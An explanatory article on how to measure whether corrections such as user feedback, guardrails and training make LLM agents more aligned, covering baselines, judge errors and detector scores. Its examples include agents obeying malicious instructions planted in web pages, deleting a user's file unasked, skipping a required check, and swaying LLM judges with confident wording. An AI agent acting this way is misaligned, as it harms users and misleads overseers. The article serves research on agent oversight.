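# Measuring whether corrections improve the alignment of LLM agents

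## What a correction is and how its effect is defined

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task for a user by taking actions, such as clicking through web pages, editing files in a code repository or operating a desktop computer. It sometimes does things the user did not want. A correction is any intervention meant to bring the agent's later behaviour closer to the user's intent. That intent includes both what the user asked for and the limits that the request implies. A correction can be a sentence from the user, a warning from a second model, a new line in the agent's instructions or a round of further training. To find out whether a correction works, researchers have to estimate how much it changed the agent's behaviour, and the estimate depends heavily on what they compare the corrected behaviour with.

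### The correction loop

A user asks a shopping agent for 66 by 66 inch blackout shades. The agent searches the shop, chooses custom-sized blackout shades and is about to press "Buy Now". *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) uses this example to illustrate InferAct, a system meant to catch such purchases before they go through. The correction then takes five steps.

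1. The agent proposes an action, in this case the click on "Buy Now". So far the mistake has cost the user nothing.
2. A detector flags the action. A detector is a model or rule that looks for misaligned actions, meaning actions that nobody could justify as serving the user's intent. InferAct guesses from the agent's clicks which request the agent seems to be serving, then compares that guess with the real request. It does this only at actions that Fang and colleagues picked by hand for their consequences, such as a purchase. DeAction, which Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built for agents that operate a computer, examines every proposed action. It is a guardrail: a detector that runs beside the agent and blocks flagged actions or sends them back for revision.
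3. Somebody gives feedback. With InferAct the user makes the final judgement and replies with a bare "wrong" or with an explanation, perhaps that the shades must measure 66 by 66 inches. DeAction writes the feedback itself and explains what is wrong with the action and what it would probably lead to.
4. The agent revises. It might go back to the search results and choose other shades. Under DeAction the new proposal passes through the detector again, and Ning and colleagues allowed at most three such rounds in their experiments.
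5. The task continues. The feedback usually stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each further action, so it can influence the rest of the run for better or worse.

### Where a correction can enter, and who supplies it

Stopping an action beforehand matters most when nobody can undo it. SeeAct, a web agent, asks the user to approve every action, which Fang and colleagues consider too heavy a burden. A correction can also arrive shortly after the action, while the run is still going. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) present a system of the same name, built for coding agents at Meta. It inspects the session in parallel so as not to slow the agent down, and adds guidance to the conversation once it is ready, without showing it to the engineer. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested two simple mid-run corrections: undoing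 the agent's last action and letting it try again, and leaving the action in place but warning the agent.

Another family of methods reviews the trajectory (the run's sequence of actions and observations) after a run has failed, then lets the agent try again with what it has learned. Fang and colleagues object that outside a benchmark, the agent often gets no signal that it failed. The review also comes too late to prevent the original mistake, since the wrong shades have already shipped.

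Corrections can also be made before the task begins. A developer can add a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of every task. Ning and colleagues tested one that warned of malicious instructions hidden in the agent's surroundings. A memory of lessons from earlier runs serves a similar purpose. A developer can also train the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it on pairs of failed and successful trajectories.

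The suppliers of corrections have different information. Users know what they wanted, or at least recognise it. A guardrail model has to infer the user's intent from the request and the screen, and sometimes gets it wrong. A developer writing a system prompt has seen neither the request nor the mistake, and has only a sense of what went wrong before. Feedback that works well when written by someone who knows the right answer may be much less effective when a guardrail writes it, so an estimate for one supplier does not transfer to another.

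### The effect as a comparison

The effect of a correction is a difference between two probabilities, on the same tasks and from the same starting state:

effect = P(aligned behaviour with the correction) − P(aligned behaviour without it)

The effect of a correction can be defined by comparing two copies of the shopping session, both made when the detector raises its flag. The agent receives the user's feedback in one copy and continues without it in the other, which is the baseline run. For the shades, the baseline is easy to predict because the click goes through and the user ends up with the wrong product. But most actions come earlier in a run, when the agent still has time to notice and undo a mistake, so the baseline has to be run to find out how it ends.

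Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with household tasks in a text simulation. They showed the agent an outdated observation, let it act for a few steps and split the run in two. One branch received a new observation of its surroundings and the other did not. Both branches started from the same simulation state and history and used the same model and settings, so any difference in their results comes from the correction. Y₁ is the result with the correction and Y₀ is the result without it, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect on a single task is Y₁ − Y₀, which is +1, 0 or −1, and the average over many tasks estimates the difference in the formula above.

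Where the runs with and without the correction split depends on when the correction is introduced. If it is a warning in the system prompt, they split at the start of the task. Training happens before the task, so its effect is measured by comparing two versions of the model on the same tasks.

We define a correction's effect in terms of probabilities because agents usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Vasudev and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.1 three times on the same 100 questions without any correction, and it got 61, 69 and 62 right. Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this noise by making the model always choose its most probable next word. Studies that don't do this need repeated runs or many tasks.

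The definition also leaves open what counts as a good result, and the effect is calculated the same way whether that is task success or alignment. Xiao and colleagues score task success, as do Vasudev and colleagues. Alignment is different from task success, and Ning and colleagues count an honest attempt as aligned even when it fails.

### The fourfold table

Suppose an evaluator runs ten shopping requests twice each, once without the correction and once with it, and sorts them by their two results. A recovery is a task that fails in the baseline run and succeeds in the corrected run. A disruption is the reverse. (Xiao and colleagues call them rescue and harm.)

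| | Corrected run succeeds | Corrected run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline run succeeds** | 4 requests: right both times | 2 requests: disruption |
| **Baseline run fails** | 3 requests: recovery | 1 request: wrong both times |

The agent gets six of the ten requests right on its own and seven with the correction. The correction's net gain is recoveries minus disruptions, divided by the number of tasks: (3 − 2)/10, or 10 percentage points. This always equals the difference between the two success rates, because tasks with the same outcome both times cancel out.

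Different tables can give the same success rates, though. If the agent gets six right without the correction and seven with it, there could also have been one recovery and no disruptions, or four recoveries and three disruptions. The difference matters to a shopkeeper, because in the last case three customers who would have received the right shades now get the wrong ones.

Real results can be worse than those in the invented table. Vasudev and colleagues let a critic, a small model trained to predict failure, interrupt the agent Qwen-3-8B on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several sources. They counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, a net gain of −4 points. One recovery came on a question about whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums. The agent's first guess was wrong, and the interruptions led it to look up the answer.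 One disruption came on a question about whether John Updike and Tom Clancy had both published more than 15 bestselling novels. Without interruption, the agent correctly answered yes. After one interruption, it submitted a line of code comparing two numbers, which was marked wrong because of its format. Whether such interruptions can produce a net benefit depends on how often the agent fails without them.

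Some of the changes in any such table are due to chance. If an agent completes a task half the time and a correction has no effect, two independent runs, one with the correction and one without, will show a recovery in a quarter of cases and a disruption in another quarter. These cancel on average, so the net gain is unbiased, but the separate counts make the correction appear to change outcomes. Running the baseline twice and comparing the two runs shows how many recoveries and disruptions to expect by chance.

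A randomised trial that gives the correction to half of the users can also estimate the net gain, but it cannot fill in the four cells because nobody can observe the same session both with and without the correction.

### Before and after, on flagged cases

Some reports on corrections give a much simpler figure, the share of cases the detector flagged that looked right afterwards. This is a before-and-after difference that counts every flagged case as wrong beforehand, so it starts from zero and cannot be negative, however much damage the correction does.

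Suppose the detector flags six of the ten requests in the earlier example, the four on which the baseline run fails and the two that end as disruptions. After the correction, three of the six are right. A before-and-after comparison counts all six as wrong before the correction, so it shows an improvement of 50 percentage points. But two of the six would have ended well without a correction, either because the flag was a false alarm (the action served the user's intent) or because the agent would have caught its own mistake. The effect on the flagged requests is therefore 3/6 − 2/6, or about 17 points. Over all ten requests it is 10 points, because the other four received no correction.

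Nanda and colleagues report that 4,723 of 5,194 coding sessions (90.93 per cent) recovered after a single intervention by Wink. A judge, which is a language model that scores behaviour, read the 15 steps after the intervention and marked a session as recovered if the flagged misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. This measure uses no baseline run, so "recovered" has a different meaning here than in the fourfold table. Because all 5,194 sessions received the intervention, the figure doesn't show how many would have recovered within 15 steps without it, and that number could be large.

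Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks in which nobody corrected the agent. The agents resolved 725 of these errors, just over half, on their own, taking a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The share resolved ranged from 33 per cent on the web tasks to 66 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop tasks. If flagged coding sessions behaved similarly, Wink's effect over 15 steps would be between 25 and 58 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the tasks are different. It could easily be too low, because Wink looks for loops in which an agent has already made much the same call three or more times, which may select for errors the agent would not have resolved on its own.

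Nanda and colleagues also compared results with and without Wink by switching it off for half of the traffic for 15 days. Among the outcomes they measured, failed tool calls and interventions by engineers were both lower with Wink on. The 90.93 per cent figure comes only from the half with Wink on.

### Three questions that papers often merge

*Was the next action fixed?* DeAction flagged 16 per cent of steps, and the agents eventually revised 78 per cent of the flagged actions into aligned ones. The revision loop ends when the guardrail accepts a revision, so the 78 per cent figure presumably depends on the guardrail's own judgements. In the shades example, a fixed action means only that the agent did not press "Buy Now" on the custom-sized pair.

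A correction can also be judged by whether the agent completed the task as the user wanted. The same guardrail made less difference by this measure, at least on ordinary desktop tasks with no attacker. The success rates of the three agents that Ning and colleagues tested changed by −2.2, +4.7 and +0.6 points. Duan and colleagues likewise found that fixing errors did not ensure that the task was completed. Agents that had resolved every error the annotators found in a run still completed the task only 60.0 per cent of the time, and resolving only some of the errors was no better than resolving none (18.0 against 20.6 per cent). For example, a shopping agent can switch to shades of the right size and then order them in the wrong colour. An agent can also complete the task but do something wrong along the way. It might order the right shades but sign the user up for a store card, which a check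 of the final order would miss.

*Did later behaviour change?* Suppose that next week the same user asks for a rug, five feet by eight. If the feedback about the shades existed only in the context of the first session, the agent no longer has it, and there is no reason to expect more care about sizes. Getting the shades right on a second try after feedback does not show that later behaviour changed either, because that is the same task with a hint.

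There is some evidence on later behaviour within a single run, but it concerns errors that agents resolved by themselves. Duan and colleagues collected 613 pairs of errors in which an agent had resolved the first before making the second. Agents resolved 76.0 per cent of the second errors when they were of the same type as the first, and 47.5 per cent when they were not. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that the experience helped. It may have helped, but the same pattern would appear without any learning if some types of error were easier to recover from than others. For example, if a website makes it easy to recover from typing into the wrong box, it will be easy both times. To show that a correction changed later behaviour, an evaluator has to give new tasks to two otherwise identical agents, only one of which received the correction.

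## Judging whether behaviour matches the user's intent

Comparing runs with and without a correction is only useful if we can tell which runs were aligned. A program can check the results of a run, or a person or language model can read the run and label it. All three methods produce errors, and if the errors are more common in one group of runs than the other, they can make the correction seem to help when it didn't.

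### Three conditions for an aligned action

Ning and colleagues call a proposed action aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. It serves the user's instruction, and not some other instruction that the agent came across, such as one planted in a web page.
2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
3. It can reasonably be read as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

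An action that breaks any of these conditions is misaligned. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a downloaded video and save them as a separate file in the same folder. The agent does so, checks the new file and deletes the video, as if tidying up. The deletion breaks the second condition, even though nobody attacked the agent and it finished the task.

The definition allows honest attempts that fail, as well as inefficient ones, such as first looking for the video in the wrong folder. The annotation guidelines also allow waiting, exploring, clicking on blank areas and trying to repair an earlier mistake. Annotators should prefer the label "aligned" for any action that could plausibly support the user's task, so some careless actions will pass. Under this rule, feedback that teaches an agent the right command may raise its success rate without making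 it any better aligned, if its earlier failures were honest.

The conditions apply to single actions, so an evaluator who wants to score whole runs needs a further rule. The obvious rule, calling a run aligned if every action in it is aligned, favours short runs. If each action has an independent 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, a run of 50 actions has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one misaligned action, and a run of 10 actions has a 10 per cent chance. A correction that made the agent give up early would therefore look like an improvement. Ning and colleagues also mention that actions that look harmless one at a time can add up to a drift away from the task, which this rule could miss.

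### The construction of MisActBench

Ning and colleagues used these conditions to build MisActBench, a test set for detectors of misaligned actions. It contains 2,264 labelled actions from 558 trajectories. Each action comes with the user's request, the history of the run and the current screenshot. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 follow malicious instructions, 210 cause unintended harm and 228 are merely irrelevant to the task.

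To collect examples of attacks, the researchers ran a variety of agents on four existing safety benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in web pages, pop-ups and documents, and kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded. Misaligned actions caused by the agent's own errors were much rarer and harder to collect. The collected runs contained 158 of them, and only about one in six was harmful.

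To get more examples of deviations, the researchers inserted them into ordinary runs. They wrote 13 templates for things an agent might wrongly do, such as deleting a file, changing its permissions or installing software. A language model picked a template that suited the task, filled in the details and chose a moment when the agent might plausibly deviate. An agent then carried out the deviation as a separate task ("delete the video"), and the researchers spliced the essential actions into the original run. They replayed the combined run from the beginning, so that later screenshots would show the consequences, and checked each result by hand.

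One annotator first removed uninformative steps, then three others independently labelled each remaining action, and the majority label was used. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When two labels are about equally common, 0.84 corresponds to two annotators agreeing on roughly 92 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreements were about how severe a harm was. The annotators could also see the screenshot taken just after the action, which is not available to a detector that has to decide beforehand.

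Ning and colleagues tested whether the inserted deviations are realistic by comparing the recall of DeAction, their own guardrail, on the two sources of errors. Recall is the share of misaligned actions that the guardrail flags. It was 66.5 per cent for the agents' own errors in the collected runs and 72.5 per cent for the inserted deviations in the synthesised runs. This is some reassurance, because DeAction should have caught nearly all the inserted deviations if they had been crude. The 6-point difference is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to +15 points, even if we treat the 158 collected cases and 280 synthesised ones (a count obtained by subtraction) as independent. Part of the difference may also come from the mix of errors, since most of the collected errors were irrelevant actions rather than harmful ones, and DeAction is worse at spotting irrelevant actions (67.7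 against 73.8 per cent).

Equal difficulty for one detector is also a narrow test of realism, because it doesn't show that agents left to themselves would make these errors, at these moments, or how often. The collected errors are an unusual basis for comparison, since they come from runs in which an attack had succeeded. In MisActBench, 44 per cent of the actions are misaligned because the researchers went looking for misaligned actions. The benchmark is good for testing whether a detector or judge recognises misalignment, but the size of a correction's effect in ordinary work has to be measured in ordinary runs.

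### Execution checks, human labels and LLM judges

An execution check is a program that inspects the environment after the agent finishes, for instance to see whether the right file exists or the right order is in the database. It is easy to repeat, and the agent's account of its own work doesn't affect the result. But it only covers what its author thought to test. A check for a correct subtitle file would pass even if the agent had deleted the video. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that, in computer-use benchmarks, a score based on the final state doesn't reflect how the agent got there.

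Sometimes the final state contains no trace of the problem. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk where the agent must check that a customer is eligible before it issues a refund. If the agent skips the check and the customer happens to be eligible for a full refund, the outcome is the same as if the agent had checked. Of the 300 faults Mohammadi inserted into correct runs, 175 left the outcome intact, so an execution check on the outcome would pass all 175. That proportion depends on which faults were inserted and doesn't measure how often real agents skip such steps.

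Execution checks also fail some successful runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the benchmarks' own rules with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories of web agents. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8 per cent of the time, but the rules passed only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, a rule written for one listing of a second-hand phone may reject an agent that finds another equally valid listing. A correction that leads the agent to an unusual solution could therefore score too low, because the check would record a disruption where the user sees none.

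People can read the whole run and notice the deleted video. Lù and colleagues asked their annotators about side effects separately from success, so they could record that a run achieved its goal but also did something unwanted. However, annotators are usually not the users, and have to infer what the user wanted from a written request. They also disagree with each other: in the same study, a second annotator of web runs agreed with the first on success 89.3 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found average agreement of 88.4 per cent between pairs of annotators of phone-agent runs, before they discussed their differences. In everyday use, users' complaints are another sign of misalignment, but a user who hasn't noticed the missing video won't complain about it.

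Researchers use LLM judges mainly because human labelling is slow and expensive. A judge can score thousands of runs and follow instructions as loosely worded as Ning and colleagues' three conditions, which would be very hard to turn into a program. But its errors depend on the evidence it receives and the question it has to answer.

### How often judges agree with people

The highest figures come from studies in which the judge marks narrow criteria. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that must suit a particular user, checked each criterion in its rubric. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave the judge grading notes and asked about one subgoal at a time. In *ClawTrack* (2026), the judge scored single turns on four dimensions, such as whether the agent was pursuing the right goal. *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, compared the fractions of a rubric that the judge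 and people marked as satisfied. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used six broader dimensions of an agent's goals, plans and actions. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Lù and colleagues instead asked the judge for a verdict on the whole run.

| Study | What the judge scored | Judge against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Rubric criteria in 100 runs | 95.7% agreement, kappa 0.89 | One annotator per run |
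| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Subgoals, with grading notes | Kappa 0.84 to 0.92 | |
| *ClawTrack* | Four scores for each of 50 turns | Kappa 0.85 | Kappa 0.87 |
| *iOSWorld* | Share of rubric satisfied in 128 runs | Correlation 0.85 | |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | Six dimensions in 117 runs | Krippendorff's alpha 0.73 and 0.67 on two subsets | 0.70 and 0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | Success of 931 runs | 76.4% to 90.9% accuracy | 88.4% agreement |
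| Lù and colleagues | Success of web runs | At best 69.8% precision | 89.3% agreement |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The rows use different measures on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the judges. Narrow questions may be easier to judge, but some of the high numbers are also partly due to how the studies counted agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted cases that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge. *iPrefBench* had only one annotator per run, so it cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge's errors and how much from the annotator's.

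Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, so for the best judge that Lù and colleagues tested, about three in ten of the runs it passed had actually failed. Their judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. Wang and colleagues tested some newer models and found that changing the model could raise or lower the accuracy of the same judging method by 5.6 to 10.5 points.

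*iPrefBench* also ran a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with the first on 96.4 per cent of success verdicts. This shows that the verdicts don't depend much on which of the two models gives them, but it isn't evidence that they are right, because two models can make the same mistakes.

To test the judge more fairly, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts label the same 100 runs using exactly the information the judge had, without seeing its verdicts. Any disagreement then comes from how they weighed the evidence. But if the evidence leaves out something the user would care about, both the experts and the judge will miss it. Catching those cases requires giving some annotators more information than the judge gets.

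### What misleads a judge

Mohammadi's support desk experiment shows that a judge can easily seem to detect faults that are absent from the text it is given. A script produced the correct runs and a program inserted one fault at a time, so the right label was always known. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault left that reply unchanged, but the judge flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of those faults, depending on the type.

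Those rates do not show that the judge can detect faults, because it flagged the clean runs from which Mohammadi made the faulty ones just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals, which here was zero. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, caught 99 per cent of all faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs.

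When the 14-billion-parameter judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. It did badly on another type of fault, an invented promise to the customer, even though the promise was visible in the reply. The promise had four possible wordings, and the judge flagged one of them every time but the other three in only one of 42 cases. So evidence and instructions both matter, and a judge that is excellent on one kind of misalignment can be nearly useless on another. These results come from two small models in one artificial setting, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to stronger judges.

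Phone agents provide a less artificial example. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a method using only the final screen and its interface elements reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, while a simple method using 48 screenshots from across the run reached 90.8 per cent. The two methods also used different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the screenshots. Still, if an agent makes the right change and then navigates away from it, the final screen provides little evidence of success.

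Side effects seem especially hard to detect, at least for older LLM judges. When Lù and colleagues had a GPT-4o mini judge look for them, only about 7 per cent of its flags matched the experts' labels, or roughly 13 false alarms for each correct flag. An evaluator who adds an LLM judge to catch what an execution check misses should test it on side effects specifically, since a judge that does well on task success may still do poorly on side effects.

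Judges can also lean towards leniency or severity. Wang and colleagues examined cases that nearly all their methods got wrong and found that one underlying model tended to reject good runs and the other to accept bad ones. In *iOSWorld* the errors were fairly balanced, with the judge too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. Balanced errors partly cancel in an average score, but they may not cancel in a comparison between two arms.

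### How judge errors change a measured gain

Let θ be the true share of aligned runs. A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of aligned runs that it passes, and its specificity, c, is the share of misaligned runs that it fails. It therefore passes 1 − c of the misaligned runs by mistake. The share of runs that it reports as aligned is

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c) = (s + c − 1)θ + (1 − c)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction based on this equation to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 estimated how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect screening test. Now apply it to both arms of an experiment and subtract. If s and c are the same in each, the last term cancels:

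observed gain = (s + c − 1) × true gain

The factor s + c − 1 is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If a judge has the same error rates in both arms and J is between 0 and 1, the measured effect of a correction will on average be smaller than the true effect but have the same sign, and a correction with no effect will on average show none. With half of Wang and colleagues' runs successful, J is roughly 2 × accuracy − 1. That gives 0.82 for their most accurate judge and 0.53 for their least accurate, so a true gain of 10 points would appear as about 8 points with the first and 5 with the second.

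Dividing the observed gain by J recovers the true gain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a single success rate, θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1), where s and c are estimated from human-labelled runs. Dividing by J also makes the interval around the gain wider, at least twice as wide when J is 0.5, and errors in the estimates of s and c widen it further.

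All this depends on equal error rates, and a correction gives the judge reasons to err differently. Suppose that half of all runs are aligned in both arms, so the correction does nothing. The judge passes 90 per cent of aligned runs in both arms. Without the correction it passes 10 per cent of misaligned runs. With it, the revised actions come with an explanation of why they are now appropriate, and the judge passes 25 per cent of misaligned runs. The reported rates are

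without: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50%

with: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 57.5%

The measured gain is 7.5 points, although no run has become more aligned. Collecting more runs makes this worse in a sense, because the interval shrinks around the wrong number. Such wording can have a larger effect. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that more confident reasoning from an agent raised its judged success about 20 points above its true success, even though its true success was nearly the same as that of a plainly worded agent.

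The general formula has one term for the real change and two for changes in the judge. Write s₀ and J₀ for the judge's sensitivity and J without the correction, f₀ for the share of misaligned runs that it passes without the correction, and s₁ and f₁ for the same rates with it. If the true share of aligned runs goes from θ₀ to θ₁, then

observed gain = J₀(θ₁ − θ₀) + θ₁(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₀)

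In the example, only the last term is non-zero, and it equals 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The terms can also be negative. For example, a judge that treats the interruption itself as a sign of trouble may fail corrected runs that were fine and hide a real gain.

Guardrails, like explanations, can cause unequal errors. A guardrail removes the misaligned actions that it can detect, and a similar model may find the remaining ones hard to judge. Suppose that 80 of 100 misaligned runs are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that a judge wrongly passes 5 per cent of the obvious runs and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. It passes 10 of the 100. If the correction repairs 60 of the obvious runs, the same judge passes 7 of the remaining 40, so its error rate rises from 10 to 17.5 per cent. This is a good reason not to use the same model as both guardrail and judge.

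*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that unequal judge errors can reverse a comparison between two models, though the data come from exam questions rather than agents. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two LLM judges' marks made it appear 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. An experiment on a correction made by training has the same form, since it compares the outputs of two versions of a model.

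When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on one model and applied them to both, the standard adjustment made the error worse, increasing the reported deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. In the invented example above, dividing the spurious gain of 7.5 points by the J of 0.8 measured without the correction would likewise increase it to 9.4 points. Adjusting each arm with its own error rates correctly returns both arms to 50 per cent. With Fiedler's data, even separate rates did not fully solve the problem. One method, which starts from the human labels for each model and relies less on the judge when the judge is less accurate, gave the right direction but put the difference at 13 to 15 points.

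Anyone evaluating a correction should therefore have people label a sample of runs from each arm, preferably without knowing which arm a run came from, and estimate s and c separately. Fiedler recommends reporting both, along with J, the difference in J between the arms, and intervals for all of them. The samples have to be larger than those in many agreement studies. If people label 50 runs from each arm and half of the runs in each arm are misaligned, the estimate of the judge's false-pass rate rests on 25 runs per arm. A rise in that rate from 10 to 25 per cent, enough to create the whole gain in the example, would be only about 1.4 standard errors, and a test would probably miss it. With 100 misaligned runs per arm, the same rise would be about 2.8 standard errors.

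It may be easier to show the judge only actions and their results, so that the explanations accompanying a revised action cannot persuade it. Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that this reduces accuracy little, if at all, on phone tasks. When the judge already had three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by 1.7 points with GPT-5-mini and not at all with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

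## Counting repairs against new failures

After labelling every run, an evaluator has to turn the labels into scores. Some scores measure the detector, which only decides when to step in, and others measure what the correction then does to the run. The detector can score well while the correction scores badly, for example if the detector finds most of the failing runs but the correction fixes few of them and spoils some that were going well.

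### Scores for the detector

Suppose people have labelled every action that a detector examined. True positives (TP) are the misaligned actions that it flagged, false positives (FP) are its false alarms, and false negatives (FN) are the misaligned actions that it missed. Most papers report some of these scores:

- Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of flags that are right. It takes no account of what the detector missed.
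- Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of misaligned actions that the detector flagged. Flagging everything gives perfect recall.
- F1, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. It gives no credit for leaving good actions alone.
- Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting misaligned actions and one for recognising aligned ones. It gives both the same weight, however rare one of them is.
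- Effective reliability is (TP − FP)/(TP + FP). It equals 2 × precision − 1, so it adds nothing to precision, but its sign is easy to read: below zero, most flags are false alarms.
- PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the detector's threshold for raising a flag varies. It averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice.

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) introduced effective reliability in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* to penalise a model more for a wrong answer than for declining to answer. Fang and colleagues adapted it to detectors. They also define a "cost", which is the total of false alarms and missed errors.

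Their tests of InferAct show how far these scores can diverge. The table below covers detectors built on Llama-3-70B. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the agent failed 182 of the 272 tasks it finished, and on HotPotQA it failed 68 of 240. Fang and colleagues count every failed run as misaligned, including honest mistakes. The flag counts follow from the published scores, and the rows for flagging everything and flagging nothing are hypothetical.

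| Benchmark and detector | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 | Effective reliability | Errors (FP + FN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, flag everything | 272 | 182 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 90 |
| WebShop, InferAct | 202 | 149 | 74% | 82% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 86 |
| HotPotQA, flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0 | 0.42 | – | 68 |
| HotPotQA, ask the model directly | 11 | 9 | 82% | 13% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 61 |
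| HotPotQA, InferAct | 54 | 24 | 44% | 35% | 0.39 | 0.59 | −0.11 | 74 |

On WebShop, F1 slightly favours a useless detector that flags every purchase, but macro-F1 doesn't, because such a detector never recognises a good purchase. On HotPotQA, asking the model whether the run is correct gives the best effective reliability and the fewest errors, although it misses 59 of the 68 failures. InferAct has the best macro-F1 but leads to more errors than using no detector.

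Of the two HotPotQA detectors, InferAct catches 15 more failures but raises 28 more false alarms, so it is the better detector if a missed failure is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a false alarm. Only the error count in the table weighs these harms against each other, and it treats them as equal. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this is too simple, since a missed error in a shop leads to returns and refunds, while a false alarm leads to frustration and extra checking.

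InferAct's PR-AUC was 0.80 on WebShop and 0.45 on HotPotQA. Flagging runs at random would score about 0.67 and 0.28, the shares of runs that failed, so most of the gap comes from the benchmarks' different failure rates. Precision and effective reliability also fall when misaligned actions are rarer, so a figure from one setting is not a reliable guide to another.

### Recovery and disruption rates

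The easiest way to score corrections is to measure the share of flagged actions that the agent revised, because this needs no baseline run. But a revision counts as a success even if the detector flagged a good action and the agent replaced it with another acceptable one.

Two rates from the fourfold table are more informative. The recovery rate, r, is the share of baseline failures that succeed with the correction. The disruption rate, d, is the share of baseline successes that fail with it. For the ten invented shopping requests, r is 3/4 and d is 2/6.

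These rates have several names. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls them recovery and harm rates, *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calls them correction and corruption rates, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) uses a correction rate and a misjudgment rate. All three study models that revise answers to questions. The arithmetic is the same for agents, but revising answers is a simpler case because the first answer is what the user would have received, so it serves as the baseline.

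A high r can simply mean that the errors were easy to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It suggests that strong models have few shallow errors left to fix. Comparing two corrections by r is therefore fair only if both are applied to the same failures.

Papers that report r often leave out d, but readers can work it out if the paper gives the success rates before and after correction. *CyberCorrect* (2026) tested GPT-4 with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Self-Refine corrected 51.8 per cent of the answers that were wrong at first, and accuracy rose from 58.4 to 70.3 per cent. Those corrections alone would have added 21.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 11.9. The 9.6-point difference came from right answers that became wrong, so d was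 about 17 per cent.

Success rates alone give only a range for the number of disruptions and recoveries. Reitich applies this to an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reconsidered its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. That drop could have come from anything from 8 disruptions and no recoveries to 17 disruptions and 9 recoveries.

### The break-even point

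Take N tasks with a baseline failure rate of p. The correction repairs a share r of the pN failures and spoils a share d of the (1 − p)N successes. Dividing by N gives

net gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d/(r + d)

Now suppose that r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, and try the correction on two sets of 200 tasks.

| | Agent fails 40% of tasks | Agent fails 10% of tasks |
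|---|---|---|
| Baseline failures | 80 | 20 |
| Recoveries | 32 | 8 |
| Baseline successes | 120 | 180 |
| Disruptions | 12 | 18 |
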